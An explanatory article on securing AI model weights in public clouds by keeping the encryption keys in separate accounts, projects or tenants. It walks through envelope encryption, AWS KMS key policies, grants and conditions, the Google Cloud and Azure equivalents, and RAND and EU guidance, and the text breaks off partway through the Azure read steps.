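# Keeping the encryption keys for AI model weights in separate accounts and external key stores

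## Model weights, cloud accounts and encryption keys

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. Many AI developers keep their weights in a public cloud, on computers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, and encrypt them there. Encryption lets the developer guard a small key instead of a very large set of files. The developer can keep the key apart from the files, in a different account with the same provider, in a tamper-resistant device that no other customer uses, or in a key manager outside the cloud. Developers hope that an attacker who takes over the account with the files will find only ciphertext, which is useless without the key.

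Whether that hope is justified depends on whose permission the cloud checks when it decrypts the weights, which people and programs have that permission, and where the weights exist unencrypted. A key in another account does little good if the cloud will use it for anyone who can read the files.

### What a thief gets

The American research organization RAND (2024) defined weights broadly in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* as all the parameters that a model learns in training. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, described them as "massive matrices". RAND estimated in 2024 that frontier models had reached terabytes of storage. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes.

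Training also produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state that the training software saves periodically so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. A checkpoint meant for resuming training must also contain the optimizer's running statistics, which can make it several times larger than the weights alone. Early checkpoints are poor models, but late ones are close to the finished model and should have the same protection.

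Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of its training without paying for it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND says the thief then needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Thiergart considers the lost investment the smaller harm. The thief can also remove the safety training, and the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what.

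A thief may not need all 2 terabytes. RAND points out that models still perform decently when each weight is reduced to 4 bits, which would shrink this model to half a terabyte. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which consist of many sub-networks, only a few of which run at a time. RAND thinks a quarter of such a model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

### What a cloud account isolates

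A cloud account is the unit within which a provider isolates resources and permissions. AWS calls it an "account", Google Cloud calls it a "project" and Azure calls it a "subscription". (An Azure "storage account" is a container for files inside a subscription.) An identity, meaning a person's login or a program's credentials, can have every right in one account and none in another until someone grants it access there. AWS recommends that customers use several accounts and manage them as one organization.

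Cloud accounts can play three roles in handling model weights. The weights account stores the encrypted weights. The workload account has the machines that load the weights for training or for inference, which means running a finished model. The key account holds encryption keys and no weights. A developer can separate these roles or give them all to one account. Administrators of the whole organization can often get into many of its accounts, so separating the roles may not stop an attacker who gains that level of access.

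### What a KMS and an HSM do

A key management service (KMS) is a cloud service that holds encryption keys and uses them to encrypt or decrypt data on request, without releasing the keys. Each key has a key policy, which lists who may use the key and who may administer it. When a program sends the service a small piece of data, the service checks the program's identity against the policy. If the program is allowed to use the key, the service encrypts or decrypts the data and returns the result.

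The keys are stored in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use keys internally and do not release them in readable form. AWS calls it industry best practice to use HSMs validated at Security Level 3 of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. AWS says it designed its own key stores so that no one, including AWS operators, can see a customer's plaintext keys or use them without the customer's permission.

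An HSM provides strong protection against copying the key, but an attacker with valid stolen credentials can still use it, because the HSM processes the attacker's requests the same way as the rightful owner's.

### Envelope encryption, on a 2-terabyte model

A 2-terabyte set of model weights is too large to encrypt directly in a key management service (KMS). AWS's service accepts at most 4,096 bytes in a direct encryption request. Cloud systems therefore use two layers of keys, which is called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key inside the KMS encrypts the data key.

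Suppose that the developer has saved its 2-terabyte model as 4,000 files of 500 megabytes each. For one file it goes like this:

1. The software that saves the weights asks the KMS for a new data key, which is 32 random bytes (256 bits).
2. The software encrypts the file with that data key, normally using the standard cipher AES-256. The result is about as large as the original.
3. The KMS encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with the wrapping key. (On AWS this happens in the same request as step 1: the caller gets back the data key twice, once readable and once wrapped.)
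4. The software writes the encrypted file to storage, puts the wrapped data key beside it, and erases the readable data key from memory.
5. Later, a machine that wants to load the model fetches the file and its wrapped data key, and sends the wrapped key to the KMS. The KMS checks the caller's permission, unwraps the data key and returns it. The machine decrypts the file in memory.

Each of the other 3,999 files goes through the same steps. In server-side encryption, the storage service performs these steps, and a permitted caller who asks for a file receives plaintext. In client-side encryption, the developer's own software performs them, and the storage service only ever holds ciphertext.

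OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* describes the same scheme for the business data that OpenAI stores for its customers. The wrapping key is in the customer's KMS. OpenAI stores each wrapped data key with the data and has to send it to the customer's KMS to be unwrapped. Because a KMS request for every read would be slow, OpenAI caches unwrapped data keys in memory, but never writes them to storage. The reason to cache is just as strong with weights. If a hundred machines each load all 4,000 files without a cache, they make 400,000 requests. The drawback is that a machine with the data key in memory can keep decrypting without another request to the KMS.

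The 4,000 data keys total 128,000 bytes, and the single wrapping key that encrypts them is typically 32 bytes long. All 2 terabytes of weights depend on that wrapping key. If it is permanently lost, so is the model, unless another copy exists.

An attacker can also take advantage of the keys being much smaller than the weights. Among its measures for well-defended developers, RAND suggests that a server with weights on it could limit its output to, for example, 400 kilobytes per hour. At that rate, 2 terabytes of weights would take about 570 years to leak, but the 4,000 unwrapped data keys would take about 20 minutes. So the limit hardly slows down an attacker who has already copied the encrypted files from a less guarded place. Permission to make 4,000 unwrap requests is enough to get the data keys, so the attacker never has to extract the wrapping key from its HSM. Arguments about where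 to hold keys are therefore mostly about permissions and very rarely about ciphers.

### Keys the provider owns and keys the customer manages

The big clouds encrypt stored data by default, which can give a false sense that the matter is settled. What the default lacks is a key that the customer controls. AWS distinguishes three types of key:

| | AWS owned key | AWS managed key | Customer managed key |
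|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the key policy | The AWS service; the customer cannot see it | The AWS service; the customer can see it | The customer |
| Can the customer see a log of its use? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where it works | Across many customers' accounts | Only in the account that contains it | In any account the customer permits |
| Who decides on rotation and deletion | The AWS service | The AWS service | The customer |

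AWS managed keys are a legacy type, which AWS stopped creating for new services in 2021. Customers now choose between a key that AWS owns and one they manage themselves. Google Cloud and Azure offer much the same choice, with provider-managed keys as the default and customer-managed keys as an option.

Encryption with a provider-owned key protects the weights on a stolen disk, but it gives the developer no separate decryption permission to withhold. The storage service decrypts the weights for every caller who passes the storage permission check. Holding keys apart from weights therefore starts with a customer-managed key. The name is slightly misleading, since the key normally still sits in the provider's HSMs and the customer manages only its policy and life cycle.

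When a customer imports its own model into Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, Bedrock encrypts the model under an AWS owned key unless the customer chooses otherwise, according to AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models*. A customer who chooses a customer managed key can write its policy, disable it, rotate it and schedule its deletion. Bedrock still needs to use that key to run the model, so it creates a grant, a standing permission to use the key on the customer's behalf. This means that Bedrock can decrypt the model, in addition to the customer's own staff and programs.

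### What encryption at rest stops

Encryption at rest is the encryption of stored data, as opposed to data in transit or in use. It works well against anyone who obtains only the stored bytes. If a disk goes missing from a data center, whoever finds it cannot read the data. An attacker who copies a storage volume into their own account cannot open it without permission to use the key. Separate keys are meant for cases where someone has access to the files but not to the key. For example, backup programs and storage administrators may have permission to read every file in the weights account, but they cannot decrypt the weights unless the key policy also lets them use the key.

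Keeping the keys separate does not protect the weights from a party who is entitled to decrypt them. The inference servers are entitled because a model has to be in plaintext in a processor's memory to run, except on special hardware that encrypts memory. Training jobs are also entitled, and perhaps some engineers who debug them. An attacker who takes over any one of these can use its permissions to decrypt the weights through the key management service (KMS). Anyone who can add themselves to the key policy can do the same.

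RAND evidently considers encryption insufficient on its own. At its third security level, even authorized staff should have no direct read access to any copy of the weights, because anyone who can read them can easily copy them.

### What guidance asks of the keys

RAND's report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. In Thiergart's summary, SL1 holds off amateurs at best, SL3 is for cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that a nation-state has made its priority target. Appendix B of the report has requirements for encryption and keys at each of the lower levels:

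- At SL1, the developer encrypts weights with at least 128-bit encryption, in storage and on untrusted networks. RAND labels this "best effort" and does not specify where the keys go.
- At SL2, the strength rises to 256 bits and all keys belong in a key management system, so that none lies around in plaintext. Decryption keys must also require authentication, for instance through a password or a device.
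- At SL3, machines that store weights or encryption keys may not double as machines for less secure uses. RAND specifically rules out devices shared with other organizations, which it notes are common at cloud providers.

RAND seems to intend an ordinary cloud KMS at SL2, but it also wants authentication to give cryptographic protection "beyond just programmatic access control", and a cloud KMS decides by checking a policy, which is programmatic access control. The mismatch is greater at SL3. On a literal reading, the standard KMS of a large cloud fails because it serves many customers from the same HSMs, so the developer would need its own. SL4 and SL5 are stricter still. The storage requirements at these three levels don't require the keys to be in a different account from the weights. They cover which machines hold the keys, and RAND leaves the permission structure around those machines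 to its general rules on access.

In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some much lower. Thiergart acknowledged that no lab publishes its level.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a newer guide, is broader and less specific about keys. It recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit, using hardware-based encryption for stored weights, and restricting access to authorized personnel. The guide's full table of controls for model weights adds backups, integrity checks, isolated storage and many other measures, but none of its controls covers where the keys should be kept or who should hold them.

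The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice dates from July 2025. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), calls it a voluntary tool with which developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most advanced models. Under Appendix 4.2 of that chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories commit to encrypting unreleased model parameters in transport and storage "as appropriate", including at least 256-bit security and "with encryption keys stored securely on a Trusted Platform ...". They also commit to decrypting parameters only for legitimate use, and only into non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off.

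A TPM is a small security chip that protects the secrets of the one computer it belongs to. It differs from an HSM that serves thousands of machines over a network, and even more from a cloud KMS. It is unclear which key the Code refers to, and whether a developer could comply by keeping data keys on the TPM of each machine that loads the model and the wrapping key in a KMS. The ambiguity may matter little in practice, because the appendix presents the TPM as a means of preventing unauthorized access in transport and at rest, and Measure 6.2 of the chapter allows signatories to substitute another safeguard that achieves the same objective. But like RAND's levels, the Code specifies a kind of hardware, and a developer could satisfy it even if a single administrator controlled both the keys and the weights.

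The duty in Commitment 6 of the Code, in the version on the website *AI Act Documents*, does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers have published little about who holds the keys to their weights, so outsiders know little about it. Developers have a good reason to withhold some details, since RAND acknowledges that AI organizations have security information they cannot responsibly share.

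A 2025 OpenAI document on security in its partnerships with governments mentions "hardware-backed security" and "strong cryptographic safeguards" for its models, terms that could describe almost any arrangement. Coverage from 2024 is slightly more specific. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported that OpenAI kept credentials and other secrets in key management services and had custom controls for unreleased weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reported that OpenAI had also proposed a goal for the industry's hardware that year, under which weights would stay encrypted until they reached the processor and only authorized processors could decrypt them. The proposal did not describe OpenAI's own practice at the time.

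Anthropic has published much more about access than about keys. Its May 2025 report on ASL-3, the third of its AI safety levels, lists encryption among network security measures, alongside segmentation and hardening, without elaborating. The report emphasizes access controls instead. Access to weights requires a second person's approval and expires after a set time, so one compromised user account is less likely to expose the weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* also describes a limit on how fast data can leave the environments where weights reside. Both measures address people and machines with authorized access to the decrypted weights, which encryption at rest does not protect.

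Amazon is the most specific of the three. It writes in its Frontier Model Safety Framework that, for models developed on AWS, it encrypts model data and intermediate checkpoints in its compute clusters with AES-256, and that AWS KMS backs the data keys. Engineers need membership in the right permission group and a hardware security token to access any of it. This is recognizably envelope encryption with a KMS at the top, and it matches the 256-bit strength and the key management system of RAND's SL2. The framework doesn't state which account holds the wrapping keys, or whether the people who administer the storage also administer the key policies. A later questionnaire under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process included a question about how developers limit access to unreleased weights. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it by referring the reader back to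 the framework.

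## Holding keys in a separate account

When the wrapping key is in a separate key account, an administrator of the weights account can't change it or give anyone permission to use it. Machines in the workload account can unwrap data keys only if the key account grants them permission.

Developers sometimes describe a weaker arrangement as separation, such as creating a key just for the weights but leaving it in the same account as the weights. A backup program without permission to use that key can then read only ciphertext, but anyone with full administrative rights in the account can usually grant themselves the permission.

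An organization might also keep the key in the weights account but make one person or role (an identity that a person or program takes on temporarily) its only administrator. On AWS, a key policy can shut out even the account's other administrators. But *KMS Key Policy Privilege Escalation*, an article on cloudonaut, a blog about AWS, warns that under some circumstances a user or role can make itself administrator of any customer managed key. Someone who controls all the identities in an account can also simply issue new credentials for the key's administrator and log in as that administrator.

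Keeping the keys in a separate account blocks both routes, but only if different people administer the two accounts. If the same engineers have full rights in both, an attacker who steals one engineer's credentials can access both accounts.

### AWS needs permission from both accounts

When a program in one AWS account uses a key in another, both accounts must allow it, according to AWS's *Allowing users in other accounts to use a KMS key*. The key policy, in the key's account, must allow the program's role or its whole account. In the program's own account, a policy in AWS's permission system, IAM (identity and access management), must allow the same operation on the same key. An IAM policy is a list of permissions attached to a user or role. AWS's *KMS key access and permissions* explains that within a single account, the key policy alone can be enough.

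Suppose that an inference server wants to load one file of the 2-terabyte model:

1. The server, using a role called Inference in the workload account, sends the file's wrapped data key to AWS KMS.
2. KMS finds that the wrapping key belongs to the key account and checks its key policy. If the policy allows neither the role nor its account to decrypt, the request fails.
3. AWS checks the IAM policy attached to the role. If that policy doesn't allow decryption with this particular key, the request fails.
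4. If both policies allow the request and no other rule denies it, KMS unwraps the data key and returns it.
5. AWS logs the request in both accounts.

Administrators in the workload account can use IAM policies to grant all or part of the access that the key policy allows, but they can't grant more. Logging in both accounts is also useful because an intruder who tampers with logs in the workload account can't reach the copy in the key account.

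### What outside accounts can do with a key

AWS restricts what a key's owner can permit to outsiders. AWS lists every KMS operation and whether it works across accounts. These are the ones that matter most for weights:

| Can work from another account | Works only from the key account |
|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt | Read or replace the key policy |
| Generate a data key | Disable or enable the key |
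| Re-encrypt a data key under a different wrapping key | Schedule or cancel the key's deletion |
| View the key's description and rotation status | Turn rotation on or off |
| Create, list, retire and revoke grants | Change the key's tags and aliases |

If a role outside the key's account tries to schedule the key's deletion, the request fails even if the key policy mistakenly allows it. A badly written policy can therefore let outsiders decrypt the weights, but not destroy the key or rewrite its policy. Policies can also make access to a key depend on its tags and aliases (labels and alternative names), so AWS warns that people who manage these can also control access to keys.

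Grants are the weak point in the left-hand column. Someone outside the key's account who can create grants can give other identities access to the key, and someone who can revoke grants can cut off a service that relies on them.

### Administering a key and using it

When a customer creates a key in AWS's web console, the people listed as key administrators can manage the key but can't initially encrypt or decrypt with it. However, AWS says they can give themselves any permission they lack, because they can change the key policy and create grants. AWS also says that anyone allowed to write the key policy can replace all of it with their own.

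The separation still forces an administrator to change something before decrypting weights, and that change appears in the log and can set off an alarm. A developer can also make the change harder. AWS suggests giving an administrator account's password to one person and its second authentication factor to another, so that neither can act alone. Anthropic similarly requires a second person to approve access to weights.

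Wildcards can undo the separation without anyone noticing. According to AWS's *Least-privilege permissions*, if the key policy and the IAM policy both allow "kms:*", meaning every operation, the holder can both administer and use the key. The sample administrator in AWS's *RBAC for Amazon KMS* has "kms:Create*", which includes creating grants. AWS adds that administrators may need fewer permissions than the sample gives them, and administrators of a key that protects weights certainly need fewer.

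### A key policy for weights

The policy below is for a wrapping key in the key account, 111122223333. The training jobs and inference servers run in the workload account, 444455556666, and use client-side encryption, so they call KMS directly.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "Administer",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/KeyAdmin"},
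      "Action": ["kms:DescribeKey", "kms:GetKeyPolicy",
                 "kms:PutKeyPolicy", "kms:EnableKey",
                 "kms:DisableKey", "kms:ListGrants",
                 "kms:RevokeGrant"],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "SaveWeights",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/Training"},
      "Action": "kms:GenerateDataKey",
      "Resource": "*",
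      "Condition": {"StringEquals":
        {"kms:EncryptionContext:Model": "model-a"}}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "LoadWeights",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": {"AWS": "arn:aws:iam::444455556666:role/Inference"},
      "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"StringEquals":
        {"kms:EncryptionContext:Model": "model-a"}}
    },
    {
      "Sid": "OnlyThroughOurEndpoint",
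      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Principal": "*",
      "Action": ["kms:Decrypt", "kms:ReEncrypt*",
                 "kms:GenerateDataKey*"],
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {"StringNotEquals":
        {"aws:SourceVpce": "vpce-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890"}}
    }
  ]
}
```

- **Administer** lets one role in the key account manage the key. The role can't decrypt, create grants or schedule the key's deletion. It could add those permissions by rewriting the policy, but the rewrite would show up in the log.
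- **SaveWeights** lets training jobs get new data keys for the checkpoints they write. They can't unwrap old data keys, so a stolen training credential doesn't open earlier checkpoints. A job that has to resume from a checkpoint would need decryption as well.
- **LoadWeights** lets inference servers unwrap data keys, and nothing else.
- **OnlyThroughOurEndpoint** rejects any use of the key that doesn't come through one private network connection.

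In a key policy, an asterisk after "Resource" means only the key the policy is attached to. In an IAM policy, the same asterisk covers every key the account has permission to use, including keys in other accounts. AWS's *Best practices for IAM policies* therefore recommends listing keys by their full names in IAM policies.

The policy omits a common statement that lets the key account grant access through IAM policies, so other administrators in that account can't use IAM policies to give themselves access to the key. But if someone deletes the KeyAdmin role, the developer needs AWS's help to manage the key again.

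### Naming a role or a whole account

The sample policy names individual roles in the workload account. It could instead name the whole account by ending the "Principal" line in ":root". AWS explains that this lets the account pass the permissions on to its own users and roles through IAM policies. Despite the name, ":root" doesn't refer to the account's root user.

Naming the whole workload account in the key policy saves work because administrators in that account can give a new cluster of inference servers access without involving the key account. If the policy names individual roles instead, someone has to make changes in both accounts for each new role.

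Naming individual roles in the key policy is worth the extra work for model weights, because few roles need to load a frontier model and those roles don't change often. Naming the whole account lets the workload account's administrators decide who can decrypt the weights, and an attacker may be one of them. Naming a role stops them from extending access to other roles, but they still decide who can assume that role.

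AWS also accepts an asterisk as the principal, which covers every identity in every AWS account. A statement that allows access to this principal is safe only with strict conditions.

### Conditions

A condition makes a statement apply only to requests with certain properties. AWS offers dozens, of which four are especially relevant to weights.

The condition aws:PrincipalOrgID compares the caller's AWS organization with the one in the policy. It catches mistakes such as a mistyped account number, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls an account inside the organization.

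A VPC endpoint is a private connection from a customer's own cloud network to an AWS service. The last statement of the sample policy, which follows an AWS example, requires requests to KMS to come through one. If an attacker steals the Inference role's credentials and uses them from a laptop at home, KMS denies the request, but this doesn't stop an attacker who is on an inference server.

The condition kms:ViaService allows a role to use the key only through a service such as Amazon S3, AWS's file storage, so the role can't send wrapped data keys to KMS directly. This suits server-side encryption but conflicts with the endpoint condition. AWS warns that requests S3 makes to KMS on a user's behalf may fail an endpoint check, even when the user's own request came through the endpoint. A developer therefore has to know whether the role or a service calls KMS before choosing between the two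 conditions.

An **encryption context** is a set of labels, such as "Model: model-a", that the caller supplies when KMS wraps a data key. KMS unwraps the data key only for a request with exactly the same labels. The labels aren't secret, but a policy can restrict a role to one label, so that servers for model A can't unwrap model B's data keys even if both models share a wrapping key.

These conditions are easy to get wrong. AWS acknowledges that its own documentation once included examples with an operator that can allow requests with no encryption context. KMS now rejects policies that combine the worst form of that operator with a context label.

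A condition in an "Allow" statement limits only that statement, so another statement or a grant can still give access when the condition isn't met. A "Deny" overrides every other permission, including grants, which is why the endpoint rule in the sample is a "Deny".

### Grants

Grants are another way to give access to a key. AWS's *Creating grants* describes how a grant names the key, the operations it allows and the identity or AWS service that can perform them. A grant takes effect without changing the key policy, so someone who reviews only the policy can miss it. A user or role in another account still needs an IAM policy in that account to use the grant.

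The permission to create grants is the risky one. Someone who gets it from a policy can grant any operation a grant can cover, even one they can't perform themselves, and AWS allows the recipient to be in a different organization. A role in the workload account that holds this permission without restrictions could therefore let an account outside the organization decrypt the weights. Someone who gets the permission from a grant can pass on only what that grant gave them.

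When an administrator uses the AWS console to add an outside account as a key user, the console also lets that account create grants, though only through AWS services that work with KMS. An administrator who writes the policy by hand can keep that restriction with the condition kms:GrantIsForAWSResource, and can also limit which operations a grant may allow and which service may receive it. For a key that protects model weights, the simplest choice is to let nobody create grants unless a service needs one.

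Amazon Bedrock needs a grant to run an imported model under a customer managed key. This grant, which AWS calls the primary grant, lets Bedrock look up the key, generate data keys, decrypt them and create further grants. Bedrock uses that last permission to create secondary grants, which allow some of the same operations, for the import job and for inference. A secondary grant ends as soon as its operation is complete, while the primary grant lasts until the developer deletes the model.

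The developer can end Bedrock's access to the model sooner by revoking the primary grant or changing the key policy. The sample policy above would probably block Bedrock from the start, because Bedrock's requests wouldn't come through the developer's endpoint.

### Key projects on Google Cloud

The equivalent on Google Cloud is a dedicated key project. Google Cloud's *Recommended practices for using CMEKs* (customer-managed encryption keys) describes a project that holds all the keys for one environment, such as production, while the applications and their data are in other projects. A developer can be the owner of an application's project, with nearly full rights there, and have no rights in the key project.

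Google Cloud uses two roles to separate managing keys from using them. Holders of the Cloud KMS Admin role can create, disable and destroy keys and decide who has access, while holders of the CryptoKey Encrypter/Decrypter role can encrypt and decrypt with them. Google recommends giving the second role only to service agents, the identities Google's own services use, because people don't need it when a storage service does the decrypting. For stricter control, Google Cloud's *Separation of duties* suggests deny policies that remove decryption rights from everyone else, and a monitoring tool that reports any identity able to both administer and use a key.

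Google Cloud differs from AWS in three ways that matter to developers. A role granted on the key is enough to use it, without a second permission from the caller's project. Permissions are also inherited from the folder and organization above the key project, so an administrator there may have rights over the keys without appearing in the project's own list. Finally, AWS logs each decryption in both accounts, but logging key use is optional on Google Cloud. Google Cloud warns that these logs can produce many entries and raise costs, but for weights, a record of each decryption and who made it is surely worth paying for.

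### Vaults in another Azure subscription or tenant

Azure keeps keys in a key vault. According to Microsoft, a storage account can use a vault in a different subscription or tenant. A tenant is an organization's directory of users and programs, and it can contain many subscriptions.

If the vault and the storage account differ only in subscription, the setup is fairly simple. The storage account reaches the vault through a managed identity, which is a login that Azure maintains for a program. The vault's administrator gives that identity permission to look up the key and to wrap and unwrap with it. But a Global Administrator of the tenant can take control of either subscription, because both depend on the same directory.

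A vault in another tenant avoids this. Microsoft's *Configure cross-tenant customer-managed keys for a new storage account* is written for software companies that store data for customers who want to hold the keys, but an AI developer could run both tenants itself. The setup goes as follows:

1. In the tenant with the weights, the developer registers an application that other tenants can install, and creates a managed identity that can act as that application.
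2. In the tenant with the keys, an administrator installs the application and gives it the role Key Vault Crypto Service Encryption User on the vault.
3. Back in the first tenant, the developer sets up the storage account with the address of the key, the managed identity and the application.

An administrator of the weights tenant can't carry out the second step, so they can't grant new access to the vault. But they control the managed identity, which already has access, much as AWS administrators control who can assume a role.

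### Whether to centralize

AWS generally recommends starting with a decentralized model, in which each account holds the keys for its own data, unless a customer can state a need for a centralized one. Older AWS guidance, *SEC08-BP01 Implement secure key management*, called it best practice to keep keys in the same account as the workload. The argument is that local administrators understand who needs access to their data, and that permissions are simpler within one account.

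AWS also gives arguments for a centralized model, in which one or a few accounts hold the keys and other accounts can only use them. AWS says this can reduce the risk that someone deletes a key by accident or that a local administrator gains extra privileges. An AWS blog post adds that the centralized model protects a key from changes if the customer no longer trusts the other accounts.

The arguments for decentralizing keys are weak for model weights. They suit a company with hundreds of databases, each run by a different team, but a frontier developer has few models, and one security team can manage their keys. Centralizing doesn't reduce request capacity, because AWS counts requests against the account that makes them. Loading 4,000 files on a hundred machines uses the workload account's quota wherever the key is. Centralizing also meets the kind of need AWS asks customers to state, because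 it reduces two risks that are severe for weights. An accidental deletion could destroy the model, and a local administrator who gains access to the key could steal the weights.

Google's advice is less consistent. In one document, Google Cloud recommends keeping keys in the same project as the data for customers who want speed and clear accountability, and in a dedicated project for those who need strict central control. Yet in the summary at the end, it tells customers not to create keys in the project with the data.

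Google identifies a danger in keeping all keys in one project. Many companies create cloud resources with automated pipelines, and a pipeline that creates keys needs administrative rights over the project that holds them. An attacker who takes over the pipeline may therefore gain control of the whole organization's keys. Google's remedy is Autokey, a service that creates keys on request, so the pipeline needs only permission to request them.

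A weights key can avoid most of this danger because it doesn't have to share an account with the company's other keys. A developer can set up a separate account for the weights keys, create the few keys by hand, and give no deployment pipeline access to the account. On AWS, the developer could also put that account in a separate organization, since key policies can grant access across organizations. Administrators of the main organization would then have no authority over the keys.

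## Whose permission is checked when weights are decrypted

A strict key policy can still let a thief read the weights, because the cloud applies the policy to whichever identity asks the KMS to unwrap the data key, which may not be the person reading the file. The request can come from the reader, from the storage service acting under its own identity, or from the developer's software after it has downloaded the encrypted file.

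The three big clouds don't match on this point. Amazon S3 checks whether the reader may use the key. Google Cloud Storage and Azure Storage check only their own identities, even when the customer manages the key. Client-side encryption leaves the storage service out of it, and works on any cloud. The difference is easiest to see with a backup program that may read every file in the weights account but has no permission to use the key:

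| | Who needs permission to use the key | What the backup program gets |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 with a KMS key | The reader | An error |
| Google Cloud Storage with a customer-managed key | Cloud Storage's identity in that project | The weights in plaintext |
| Azure Storage with a customer-managed key | An identity linked to the Azure storage account | The weights in plaintext |
| Client-side encryption | The software that decrypts the file | Ciphertext |

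### A read from Amazon S3

An inference server in the workload account needs one of the model's 4,000 files. The file is in a bucket, S3's container for files, in the weights account, and the wrapping key is in the key account. AWS describes the exchange between S3 and KMS, which for this server goes as follows:

1. The server, using the role Inference, sends S3 a signed request for the file.
2. S3 checks that the role's IAM policy allows it to read the file. The bucket belongs to another account, so the bucket's own policy must allow it too.
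3. S3 takes the wrapped data key from the file's metadata and sends it to KMS.
4. KMS checks that the Inference role may decrypt with the wrapping key. Both the key policy and the role's IAM policy must allow it.
5. KMS returns the unwrapped data key to S3, which decrypts the file, sends the plaintext to the server and erases the data key from memory as soon as it can.

S3 sends the decryption request to KMS, but the user or role that requested the file needs permission to decrypt with the file's key. AWS confirms that S3 checks for this permission.

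AWS's *How to use KMS and IAM to enable independent security controls* recommends giving the bucket and the key to different teams. If the bucket team mistakenly lets the wrong person read files, that person's downloads still fail. The post's own example contains such a mistake. Its policy for bucket administrators is meant to stop them from reading files, but the rule names only the bucket, not the files inside it, so it wouldn't block a download. The administrators still couldn't read the files, because their role has no permission to use the key.

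A caller who has permission to read the file but not to use the key gets an error, according to AWS, and no ciphertext to save for later. An attacker who goes through S3 therefore needs both permissions at the same time. To diagnose the error, AWS suggests looking up the file's metadata, which includes the full name of the key and, within it, the number of the account that holds the key. An intruder could use the same lookup to learn which account to attack next.

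### Checkpoints under the wrong key

The key account controls who can decrypt a file only if S3 encrypted the file with that account's key. A training job in the workload account might upload a checkpoint and request KMS encryption without naming a key. If the bucket has no default key, AWS says that S3 uses the AWS managed key of the uploading account. If the job names the key by its alias, KMS looks up the alias in the caller's account and may find a different key there.

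AWS recommends using the key's full name. Its post on independent controls adds a bucket policy to reject any upload that doesn't specify the right key. Setting a default key on the bucket is weaker, because the uploader can still choose another one. Neither the policy nor the default key changes files already in the bucket.

S3's own encryption also makes it harder to let a training role write checkpoints without letting it open old ones. Upload tools usually split large files into parts, and a job that uploads in parts needs permission to decrypt as well as to generate data keys. With client-side encryption, the job only needs permission to generate data keys.

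### S3 Bucket Keys

S3 normally calls KMS each time someone reads a file. An optional setting called Bucket Keys reduces these calls and can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99%, according to AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*. KMS generates a key for the bucket, which S3 keeps for a limited time and uses to handle the data keys of individual files.

While S3 holds the bucket key, later requests that use it don't call KMS and aren't checked against the key policy. S3 fetches the bucket key at least once for each requester, so a role that never had permission to use the wrapping key still gets an error. But if the key's administrator removes a role from the policy, that role may be able to keep reading files until S3 discards the bucket key.

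The KMS log also becomes much less useful, because it has fewer entries and they name the bucket instead of the file. S3 treats programs as one requester if they use the same role with the same restrictions. If a hundred inference servers share a role and an attacker uses one of them to download all 4,000 files, the KMS log may show nothing unusual. S3 can log each download itself, but administrators of the weights account normally control that log.

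With S3 Bucket Keys, a key policy also can't restrict access to individual files. By default, S3 supplies the file's full name as the encryption context, so a key policy can limit a role to one model's files in a shared bucket. With Bucket Keys, S3 supplies only the bucket's name, so the developer would need a separate bucket for each model to enforce the same limit.

AWS offers Bucket Keys for workloads that access millions or billions of files. They have little benefit for a model with 4,000 files, and a developer should leave them off for weights. However, a program can override the bucket's setting for each file it uploads.

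### A read from Google Cloud Storage

On Google Cloud, the bucket is in the weights project and the wrapping key is in a key project. The same read has fewer checks:

1. The inference server asks Cloud Storage for the file, using its own identity.
2. Cloud Storage checks that this identity may read the file.
3. Cloud Storage, acting as its service agent in the weights project, asks Cloud KMS to unwrap the data key. Cloud KMS checks that the agent may decrypt with the wrapping key and that the key is enabled.
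4. Cloud Storage decrypts the file and sends the plaintext to the server.

When a server requests encrypted weights, Google Cloud checks whether its service agent, an account that Google manages, may use the key. The server doesn't need that permission; Google Cloud says, "No additional requester access is required." It also says the request fails if the service agent loses its permission or an administrator disables the key.

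This also means that giving two models in the same project separate keys doesn't control who can read each one. The same service agent uses both keys, and only the storage permissions determine who can read which model.

Cloud Storage also lets the caller supply the encryption key with each request. A reader without the key can't get the file, but the developer has to deliver the key itself to every machine that loads the weights, and any of them could leak it.

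### A read from Azure Storage

Azure Storage protects all the files in an Azure storage account with one root key, and the customer's key in the key vault wraps that root key. Microsoft describes how Azure Storage uses the vault, and a read goes like this:

1. The inference server asks Azure Storage for the file.
2. Azure Storage checks that the server may read the file.
3. Azure Storage logs in to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, as the Azure storage account's managed identity and asks the vault to unwrap the root key. The vault checks that identity's permission.
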